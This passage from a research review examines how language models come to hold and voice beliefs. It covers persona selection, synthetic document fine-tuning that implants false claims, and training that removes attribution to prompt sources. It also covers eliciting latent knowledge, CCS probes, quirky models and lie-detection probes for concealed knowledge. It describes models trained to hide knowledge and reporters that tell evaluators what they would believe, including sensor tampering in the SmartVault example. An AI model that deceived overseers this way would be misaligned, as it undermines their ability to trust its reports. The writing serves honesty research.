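Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed the second account in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. No author is right about everything, so a model can't learn what is true by copying one of them. The researchers suggest that the model groups authors who are right about different subjects by features they share, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The model can then infer from a question whether a truthful or an untruthful kind of author should answer it.

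They tested this idea with invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction, so 3 and 2 could give either 5 or 1. Every training equation began with its author's name. Three authors used all four operators, while four others used only the first three. They then tested what a small transformer would predict for those four authors on the fourth operator.

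In one version of the data, two of the three main authors were nearly always right and the third was nearly always wrong. With this version, the model predicted correct answers for a new author who had been right so far, and false answers for one who had been wrong. In the other version, each main author was right about only two operators, with little overlap. With that version, the model tended to give false answers for the most accurate new author, because the most similar main author was wrong about the fourth operator.

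Probes also showed that the model had both answers available before it gave one. At the equals sign, the probes decoded the true answer with 92 to 100% accuracy and the false one with 79 to 96%, regardless of the author. Their accuracy for the result of an unrelated operation was only 24 to 48%. If large models work this way, truthfulness training may only need to change which answer they give.

Real authors aren't labeled, and truthful ones don't agree on everything. The model also couldn't learn which group was right, only that there were two consistent groups, because the researchers had decided at random which meaning counted as true. The quality of a truthful persona of this kind is limited by the quality of the examples developers use to select it.

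Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the idea to chat assistants, treating each training answer as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. They cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Bird names don't imply that number, but an author from that period would have given it. The two accounts can overlap, since Marks and colleagues include beliefs among the traits that training refines. Training might select a persona and also change what that persona believes.

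### What carries over to other questions

Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chat model, on answers from TruthfulQA and tested it on 164 other TruthfulQA questions. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers. The last column covers 83 questions from a separate collection of misconceptions.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
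|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |

The rise from 39% to 74% is what the persona account predicts, and it also appeared when the researchers held out whole categories of question. A quarter of the training data worked as well as all of it, which suggests the model wasn't learning the answers one by one.

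However, many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, so the model may partly have learned to answer "no". On the separate collection, training on true answers raised the score by only five points, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it by 23. So the evidence that training can select an untruthful persona is stronger than the evidence that it can select a truthful one.

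Training on trivia didn't help Alpaca, but ordinary training data sometimes does help. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes several datasets meant to make censored models more honest. A general set of instructions and answers, included as a control, also produced high honesty scores, so an improvement after honesty training doesn't always come from the honest content.

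*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports results that are harder to explain with the first account. The researchers trained models to write biographies, using either Wikipedia text or the models' own writing. They filtered the models' writing by keeping either random claims, claims that Wikipedia supported, or claims that a probe on the model's activations classified as true. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B on people it hadn't seen in this training.

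| Training text | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Own writing, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own writing, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own writing, checked by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Much of the improvement came from the model making fewer claims, since even training on random claims raised accuracy by 24 points. But the text chosen by the probe produced a more accurate model than the text checked against Wikipedia, even though it contained more errors. This suggests that the training didn't work by adding true claims. The researchers think that training on unfamiliar facts, even correct ones, encourages a model to make claims about things it doesn't know, while training on claims it already treats as true teaches it to stay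 within its knowledge.

This behavior carried over to other subjects, though not always. Training Mistral on plots of books and films raised its accuracy on biographies from 29.6% to 68.6%. Training Llama-2 on medical definitions did not improve its accuracy on plots, which was 47.4% before and 46.4% after.

Developers may be able to predict how far a persona will spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when fine-tuning updates all of a model's layers, the rate at which the model shows a persona on the kind of question it was trained on often predicts the rate on other kinds. An unsafe persona spread more when training changed only earlier layers than when it changed only later ones. Nobody has shown the same for a truthful persona.

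### Answering immediately and after reasoning

A model asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true can say "yes" at once, without working through the proof. Its answer probably comes from what people have written, with extra weight on texts that fit the question and resemble the sources that truthfulness training rewarded. This kind of weighted vote can outperform most of the individual authors, as the chess models did, but it will fail on subjects where nearly all the authors were wrong.

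Selecting a truthful persona can improve such a vote by giving better authors more weight, but it can't supply an answer that none of them had.

Written reasoning gives a model another way to reach the truth, because the model can check a claim step by step before answering, and those steps have a good chance of affecting the answer. But reasoning also starts from what the model already treats as true. If training has implanted a false claim deeply enough, more reasoning may only produce better arguments for it.

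### Training that changes a claim

Synthetic document fine-tuning is the clearest case of training that changes what a model holds to be true. Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which a false claim was true, including its causes and consequences. A language model then proposed many kinds of documents from that world, such as news articles and textbooks, and wrote and revised them. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a masked label on each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

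They did this for 24 claims, from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods, and compared the method with a persuasive prompt and with direct edits to the weights. The three tests of belief depth gave different results.

On generalisation, prompting and document training both did well, while direct editing mostly failed.

To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This barely affected the claims from document training but greatly weakened those from the prompt. Qwen3-32B also kept its implanted claims through as many as 1,200 tokens of critical thinking, and it rarely changed a position it had taken early in its reasoning.

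In the representation test, ordinary truth probes classified most implanted claims as true, whether they came from documents or from the prompt. But the model abandoned the prompted claims under pressure, so a truth probe can't distinguish a claim the model believes from one it accepts only provisionally.

A stricter probe did better. The researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller Llama model, trained probes to tell true from false on all subjects but one, then tested them on the remaining subject. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before. Even when a probe catches a falsehood, the model may not disbelieve it. The probe may instead be detecting words that express surprise, which were unusually common in the synthetic documents.

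So training can change a model's claims as well as select its persona, and the data's format may influence which happens. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compares two formats. Training on liberal or conservative conversations affected a model's behaviour in a later task on gender bias. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis shifted the model's answers to closely related questions but not its behaviour in other tasks. This is roughly what we'd expect if conversations mainly shape a model's persona and documents mainly teach it claims about the world. But the two kinds of data also covered different topics, so format may not explain all of the difference.

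### Training that removes the source

A developer might want a model to state what it knows without saying "according to" before every fact. The tag experiments in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* test how well training can get a model to do this when the fact came from the prompt. An answer counted as a success only if it relied on the false fact in the tag and never mentioned the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning.

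The original model, Qwen3-8B, usually named its source when it went along with such a fact. After it was trained on 10,000 other false facts, its success rate on new facts rose from 0.09 to 0.86. In one example, the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates had founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. Asked how old the company was, the trained model wrote, "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995," although the date was in the tag a few lines earlier.

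The score combines accepting the fact with not naming the source, but a smaller experiment with 40 training facts measures the two separately. Training made the model more likely to accept new facts and less likely to name the source of those it accepted. The original model accepted 30% of new facts and named the source for about three-quarters of those, while the trained model accepted 57% and named the source for fewer than half of those.

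The researchers then added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model with 1 if it treated the fact as true without mentioning the prompt, and 0 otherwise. This made the behaviour more consistent across formats. Before this stage, success fell from 0.77 when the fact appeared as a sentence to about 0.4 when it appeared as a news article or policy document. Afterwards, success was at least 0.69 in every format.

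These beliefs still held up less well under challenge than those from synthetic document fine-tuning. The reward helped somewhat when a user objected twice and cited authoritative sources, but it slightly lowered success on questions that assumed the true fact.

The researchers warn that they had trained the model against their own measure, so the reward could have taught it to stop mentioning the prompt without changing what it believed. They therefore also looked at which words its middle layers favoured as it answered. When the supplied fact was false, the original model's layers favoured words such as "false" and "wrong", but the trained models' layers hardly did.

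This is some evidence against hidden disbelief. It doesn't show that the model lost track of the source, because a model can accept a fact and still encode that it came from the prompt. Afendulev and colleagues' method of swapping cached activations could test whether the model still encodes the source.

Removing attribution was also harder in a larger model. After document training, Qwen3.6-27B accepted about 90% of new facts, but it accepted no more than 20% without citing the prompt.

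### Should a truthful answer give a verdict?

Suppose a user asks a question on which sources disagree. The model could give a verdict, report who says what, or do both.

When a question is settled, most people want a direct answer. A list of opinions doesn't help someone who asks whether the Earth is flat, and it could suggest that the question is open. A report of what a source says can also be true without telling the user whether the source is right, since "the pamphlet says that the Earth is flat" is accurate whatever shape the Earth is.

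Training for verdicts means rewarding the right answer and keeping it stable. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, began with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8%. They then taught another model 100 new facts and trained it to answer prompts containing extra text the way a frozen copy answered them without that text. Schuster and colleagues used a similar method with repeated tables.

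When given misleading context, the trained model answered correctly 60.6% of the time on average, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. But the training target penalises any change of answer, even in response to a genuine correction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method could make a model keep wrong answers despite evidence against them.

An attributed report is most justified when the evidence is divided or the dispute is about values. It lets users check the sources and judge for themselves, and it doesn't hide the disagreement behind a confident sentence. *Adaptive Question Answering* (Shaier, Kobren and Ogren, 2024) turns this into a training target. The model should give one answer for each conflicting document, with a citation, and is scored on how many of the accepted answers it gives and how many of its citations are right.

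Without examples or fine-tuning, the Llama-2 model with 70 billion parameters gave at least one accepted answer to 54.8% of ambiguous questions, but it gave both accepted answers to only 4.3% and never cited a document. Fine-tuning the smallest Llama model raised the share of questions it answered with both by about 33 percentage points. In some datasets, however, Shaier and colleagues created the conflict by replacing a name in one copy of a passage. A model gets full marks for reporting both the planted name and the real one, whether or not it can distinguish them.

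An answer that does both might say that a health agency and a blog disagree, name their claims, and add that the agency is very probably right. To train for this, a developer could score the two parts separately:

score = 0.5 × (share of sources reported correctly) + 0.5 × (1 − (p − outcome)²).

Here p is the probability the model gives to a claim, and the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the model can say "90%" and be right nine times out of ten. If it does this and also reports every source correctly, it averages 0.955. If it gives only the probability, it averages 0.455. If it reports every source correctly but always says "50%", it averages 0.875, only 0.08 less than the highest of these scores. A developer who wants the model to commit to a view on whether claims are true would therefore have to give more weight to the part of the score that depends on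 p.

The two parts also need different evidence. Anyone can check the documents to see who said what, so developers can train the reporting part directly on disputed questions. Training the verdict requires a known outcome, which disputed questions usually lack, and human raters can only reward what they believe. Developers would have to train verdicts on settled questions and hope that the skill carries over to open ones. It mostly won't carry over if training only changes individual claims. It might if training selects a persona, but only where the authors who were right about the settled questions are also right about the open ones.

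## Can a model's own belief be separated from the views it can voice?

If developers reward correct answers to settled questions, a model will do well whether it reports what it believes or gives the answer it predicts its evaluators would reach. The two strategies produce different answers only when the evaluators are wrong, and then nobody can use the evaluators' judgement to tell which strategy the model is using.

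A model can voice the evaluators' view, just as it can voice Darwin's or a congressman's. To find the model's own belief, researchers would have to separate it from all of these views.

### Two reporters that fit the same data

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gave this problem its name and its standard example. An AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond. Its predictor takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what a camera will show, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. But if the predictor predicts good footage because of the tampering, it must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

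An obvious remedy is to train an extra output, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" It would be trained on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's internal account of events into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the footage.

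If the people labelling the training data make no mistakes, both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they fit the data equally well. If the people do make mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues don't estimate how often training would produce a human simulator. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected this one because of that possibility alone.

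### Searching for knowledge without labels

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), an early method for looking inside a model for what it believes without using human labels. CCS relies on consistency: exactly one of a claim and its negation is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1.

The method turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻), and records the model's activations for both. It rescales the "Yes" and "No" activations separately, which removes the average difference between the two groups. It then trains a probe, p, to minimise this loss, added up over all the questions:

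loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises uncertainty, since otherwise the probe could output 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and 1 and 0 give zero. Calculating the loss doesn't require the right answers, but someone still has to decide which end of the probe's scale means "true".

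Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can bring this loss to zero by detecting any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give x⁺ a probability of 1 and x⁻ a probability of 0 when a question has an even number of words, and do the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and the smaller one would always be 0, so the loss would be zero even though the probabilities don't depend on the correct answer.

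The proof shows only that such probes are possible. A linear probe can learn the property only if the model's activations represent it in a suitable form, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice.

### Finding Alice's opinion

The researchers used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, and had CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods classify film reviews as positive or negative. All the methods did well on ordinary prompts. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The simpler methods and many of the CCS probes now detected which word was added.

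The next experiment is closer to the problem of separating sources. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review. The researchers chose that opinion at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The model's activations still encoded the sentiment, because they split first by Alice's opinion and then, within each group, by the review's sentiment.

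Following Alice made sense here because the text ended with "I think it is", and a speaker who copies Alice would repeat her opinion. In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice identifying the topics of several texts correctly, except that she always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not include her answer for the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. The simpler methods usually still found the right topic.

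Farquhar and colleagues warn that these probes may not represent a character's beliefs. In the film experiment, a probe could succeed by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. Either way, they argue, a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the views of political groups, famous people and believers in various superstitions. Each set of views can be consistent, so adding more consistency requirements is unlikely to single out the model's own views.

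### Models that answer as Alice and as Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, to give wrong answers under known conditions. They trained each model on 12 tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 14 = 47. He calls a product review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words.

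The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A probe that had learned to detect what the model was about to say would give Bob's answer, while one that had learned to detect the right answer would still give that. Most probes in the middle layers still gave the right answer, but some in later layers gave Bob's.

To measure this, the researchers calculated

gap recovered = (probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

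The floor is the AUC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. CCS recovered 54% on this harder test. Because CCS needs no labels, the researchers could also train it on all the questions, but it then recovered 15%.

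The results for addition are unsurprising because the model needs the true sum to work out Bob's answer. Bob's rule for product reviews requires only the word list, yet the best method recovered 92% of the gap on hard reviews. This is good evidence that a model can represent a correct answer while giving a different one, even when its task doesn't require the correct answer.

This result is weaker evidence that the correct answer is the model's own belief, since Alice is a character too. Mallen and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training probes to predict Bob's answers and testing them on Alice's prompts. These probes didn't switch to the model's new answers either, which suggests that Bob's view could still be decoded while the model answered as Alice. If so, a view can persist when the speaker changes without being the model's own.

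Quirky models are now old and small, but later work has continued the approach. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to uncover such secrets was to write the opening words of the model's answer and let the model continue, without reading its activations. The continuation often revealed the secret. This helps an auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something, but the opening words may also change which character the model is writing as.

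### What an internal state needs to count as a belief

CCS failed partly because it tested for only one feature of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, which an internal state can meet to different degrees:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about things we would expect the model to know.
- Coherence: it treats related claims consistently, for instance by not accepting both a claim and its negation.
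- Uniformity: the same kind of state represents truth across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state when it decides what to write.

Alice's opinion of the film reviews can be coherent, but it isn't accurate. Probes found correct answers in Bob's prompts, but the model doesn't seem to use them in its answers about reviews. Some truth probes fail on negated statements or harder questions, which raises doubts about whether models represent truth uniformly.

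A persona's view could meet all four conditions. A well-informed assistant persona would be accurate and coherent across many subjects, and the model would use that persona's view whenever it wrote as the assistant. The conditions therefore help reject accidental patterns, but they can't establish whether a belief belongs to the model or to a persona.

The philosopher and computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein use their comparison to evolution to reply that a system may track the truth as a means to some other goal. They accept that models may have no state that meets their conditions for belief, and think it would then not be very useful to describe models as having beliefs.

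Herrmann and Levinstein also acknowledge that the usual ways of measuring human beliefs work poorly on models. Economists can pay people for forecasts under a rule that makes honest forecasts earn the most on average. For example, if the payment is $1 minus the squared error, a person who is 70% sure of something expects to earn 79 cents by saying "70%" and 70 cents by saying "100%". A model can't receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care, so they prefer to look inside the model.

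### A proof about training on feedback

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned Christiano and colleagues' informal argument into a theorem. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report can therefore be honest without being truthful.

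Their framework represents both the world and the agent's beliefs as causal models, which specify how variables such as rainfall and temperature affect each other. Several assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in reality. The agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so every question is about something the agent represents. The agent is never wrong about what it observes. The main results concern "robustly capable" agents, which choose the best available policy whenever conditions change. But the developers' feedback can't depend directly on facts the developers can't observe.

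The first result is that if an agent is capable enough and has the information it needs to identify the right answer, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Developers who can check answers can therefore encourage honesty by rewarding truthful answers.

The other results concern an evaluation simulator, a human simulator that can imitate any kind of evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will be an evaluation simulator. An honest agent would lose reward whenever it disagreed with one of these mistakes.

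The impossibility theorem applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. Suppose an engineer correctly judges every program that an AI checks during training. The AI could get full reward by saying whether the code works or by saying what the engineer would conclude. These policies differ only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training method is indifferent between all robustly capable agents, it may produce an AI that follows either policy.

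So no method that meets these conditions can guarantee an honest agent, but the theorem doesn't show that a dishonest one is likely. Real training probably finds some solutions more easily than others, though nobody has shown whether it generally favours the translator or the simulator. A method could also avoid this limit by basing its feedback on what happens inside the agent. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability for this, but it would need a more reliable signal than the one CCS found.

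*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes another approach, in which developers train a second persona within the same model to report what the model knows. The persona can draw directly on the model's internal states, which an outside observer can't do. But the persona could still learn to say what the evaluators expect if the training rewards only its answers.

The theorem also assumes that an agent has a single model of the world. A language model might instead represent many perspectives without treating any of them as its own. The definition of honesty would then apply only once someone specified whose best guess the model should report.

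### Do decisions reveal more than stated probabilities?

Researchers can test whether a model acts on the beliefs it reports even though they can't pay it. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked the models to decide whether to diagnose the disease in the same patient, rule it out or defer.

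If a model's stated probability reflects everything it knows about whether a patient is ill, its diagnosis shouldn't add any information. Suppose a model puts the risk at 30% for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill. It diagnoses the disease in 40 of them, including 24 who are ill, and rules it out in the other 60, including 6 who are ill. The disease is then present in 60% of the patients it diagnosed and 10% of the rest, so the model must have had information about these patients that it left out of its probabilities.

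Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed, though often by a small margin. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by an average of 15% for Llama and 5 to 6% for the other models. Rounding could explain part of this reduction, because if a model says "30%" for anything between 25% and 35%, its decisions can still reflect differences within that range.

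The second condition was that decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met it, six were consistent with a weaker version, and only Llama on fever clearly violated it.

The researchers proved that these two conditions are all that such a test can check without assuming what the agent wants. If a model meets both, its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of some roughly rational decision-maker who holds the stated belief. A model could still misreport its belief and pass, for example by consistently understating a risk and making all its decisions to match.

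For probabilities to be coherent, a patient's overall risk should equal the average of the risks for each possible value of an unknown attribute, weighted by how likely each value is. The models' probabilities typically broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical model's did, and no model was consistently the best. So a stated probability can guide decisions fairly well even when it is inconsistent with the model's other probabilities.

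Smolin and Wilder's study suggests that the strongest models report their working beliefs well. The researchers checked how well a single stated probability could replace the hidden number they had inferred from all of a model's answers about a case:

share recovered = (C from one stated probability − 0.5) / (C from all other answers − 0.5).

C is the fraction of pairs that a prediction puts in the right order, and guessing would give 0.5. For example, if all the other answers gave a C of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the stated probability's share of the other answers' improvement over guessing would be 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%. Smolin and Wilder found that this share was more than 90% for the best models. Weaker models' stated probabilities were much less useful.

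The strongest models also stuck more closely to instructions about when to act. When told to act only if the probability exceeded 20%, they started acting near that point, and they did much the same when the researchers expressed the threshold as a bet or as a penalty for errors. Weaker models often accepted a bet only at a higher probability.

The two studies are compatible. Yamin and colleagues tested whether decisions contain any additional information about the patient, and counted even a small amount as a failure. Smolin and Wilder measured how much of a model's other behaviour its stated number predicts, and included newer models such as GPT-5.6.

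### Do hidden states contain more than the answer?

A model's activations might still contain knowledge that affects neither its stated probabilities nor its decisions. But several studies from 2026 suggest that when a model is trying to answer a question, reading its activations usually reveals little that its output doesn't.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much activations help predict whether a Qwen or Llama model has made an error, compared with using the output alone. On multiple-choice questions, activations raised the AUC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a task that depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, activations raised it by less than 0.005. The second task left little room for improvement, since the identifier alone gave an AUC of 0.98 for Qwen.

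*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that a simple classifier using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on models that wrote free text. It also found that rough automatic methods of marking answers right or wrong could make a probe look better than it was. However, it found some concealed knowledge in a controlled task, in which a model judged where an ant would end up after moving around a grid. On short paths, the model's output scored 0.59 and a probe scored 0.70, while guessing would score 0.50. On paths too long for the model to follow silently, both scored close to guessing.

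A probe may succeed without detecting anything specific to the model it reads. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. On standard tests, probes that read the model's own activations did no better than probes that read another model's. They suspect this is because different models tend to get the same questions right, which could hide any information found only in a model's own activations.

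Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that when a model's false answer draws on associations it has learned about the subject, the model's activations largely overlap with those for correct answers. False answers without such associations are much easier to detect. A model that believed its false answer would probably show the same overlap, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a model knows the truth whenever it is wrong.

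*Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model trained on a language model's activations often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's own written answers, especially for less common statistics. Training the linear model took only a few dozen correct values, but these add outside information, which makes it harder to call the estimates the language model's beliefs. In some tests, however, the researchers trained the linear model only on other statistics, and it still did better than the written answers.

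A model's belief and the view it voices may differ most when it conceals an answer. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique that checks whether a suspect reacts more strongly to the true detail of a crime than to invented ones. The method shows a model a question with candidate answers and uses the model's internal states to identify the one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, the method was 70 to 87% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, but fell to the level for unknown answers after training had removed the knowledge.

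These results suggest that when a model tries to answer honestly, its answers reveal most of what it knows, and that its activations are more useful when it has a reason to say something else. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained one probe to detect whether a maths problem could be solved and another to detect whether the model would say so. The two probes used different directions, and in every model, what the model would say was easier to detect. A probe meant to find what a model knows could therefore easily pick up what it plans to say instead.

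### One belief or one stable persona?

Suppose a model gives the same probability however someone asks, and its decisions are consistent with that probability. It may have one estimate that it uses whatever character it plays. Or fine-tuning may have taught it to play the same assistant every time, and it may use that estimate only as that assistant. Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts can't distinguish these explanations because none changed the persona.

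One could repeat their experiment with several personas. A cautious doctor and a relaxed one might order tests at different levels of risk, but if they share an estimate of each patient's risk, they should rank the patients in the same order. A folk healer who relies on other symptoms would rank them differently, but a model with its own belief could also produce that ranking by imitating the healer. If personas with no stated disagreement about medicine still ranked patients differently, that would be evidence that each persona has its own estimate.

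An experiment on the model's activations could show whether the healer's answers depend on a shared estimate. Researchers would find a signal for some claim while the model played an honest assistant, then reverse that signal while it played other characters.

| Character | If the characters share an estimate | If the estimate belongs to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Honest assistant | Changes from "yes" to "no" | Changes from "yes" to "no" |
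| Liar | Changes from "no" to "yes" | Stays at "no" |
| Person who firmly believes the opposite | Stays at "no" | Stays at "no" |

The liar is the most important character to test, because a liar needs to know the truth to avoid it. If the same intervention changed the assistant's and the liar's answers in opposite directions, it would have changed something both characters use, not just the word the model was about to write. Quirky models would be a good place to start testing this. Changing the model's internal value for a sum should change both Alice's and Bob's answers, since Bob's error depends on the true sum. Changing its internal signal for a product review's sentiment should change only Alice's answer.

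The evidence is mixed. Prompting a model to play Darwin left most of its truth signal in place, which suggests that the model uses the same estimate of settled facts in and out of character. But the signal reversed when the speaker changed in a scripted argument about machine consciousness, where the right answer may depend on which character is speaking.

Even a single persona may not have a fixed belief about an uncertain claim before it starts to reason. In Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment, which used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, the reasoning the model had just written accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities it stated for a case. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions that followed another. The belief seems to come partly from the trained weights and partly from the model's reasoning about the case.
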